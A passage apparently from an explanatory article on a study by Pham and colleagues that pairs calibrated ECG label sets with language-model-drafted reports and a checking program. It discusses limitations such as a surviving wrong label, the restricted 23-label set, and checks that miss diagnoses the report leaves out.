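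In one case, a patient had four findings, including a heart attack pattern and a complete right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical system. The network's probabilities alone gave a set of seven labels. Adding the similar recordings removed two wrong labels and kept all four true findings, but left a wrong label for a heart attack in another part of the heart, which only one of the ten similar recordings had. The checking program would let a report name that diagnosis because it compares the text only with the set.

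The 23 labels also leave out common problems such as atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm). A single target applies to all findings, although Pham and colleagues acknowledge that missing a sign of acute heart damage is worse than missing a vague abnormality. They leave separate targets for future work. They did not test the reports with clinicians or say how often the checking program rejected a draft.

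The two checks look for added diagnoses and invented measurements, but not omissions. If the language model dropped a diagnosis while shortening the text, the report could still pass both checks, and the guarantee would no longer hold for someone who read only the report. A hospital could fix this by also rejecting any report that leaves out a diagnosis from the calibrated set, or by printing that set above the report.
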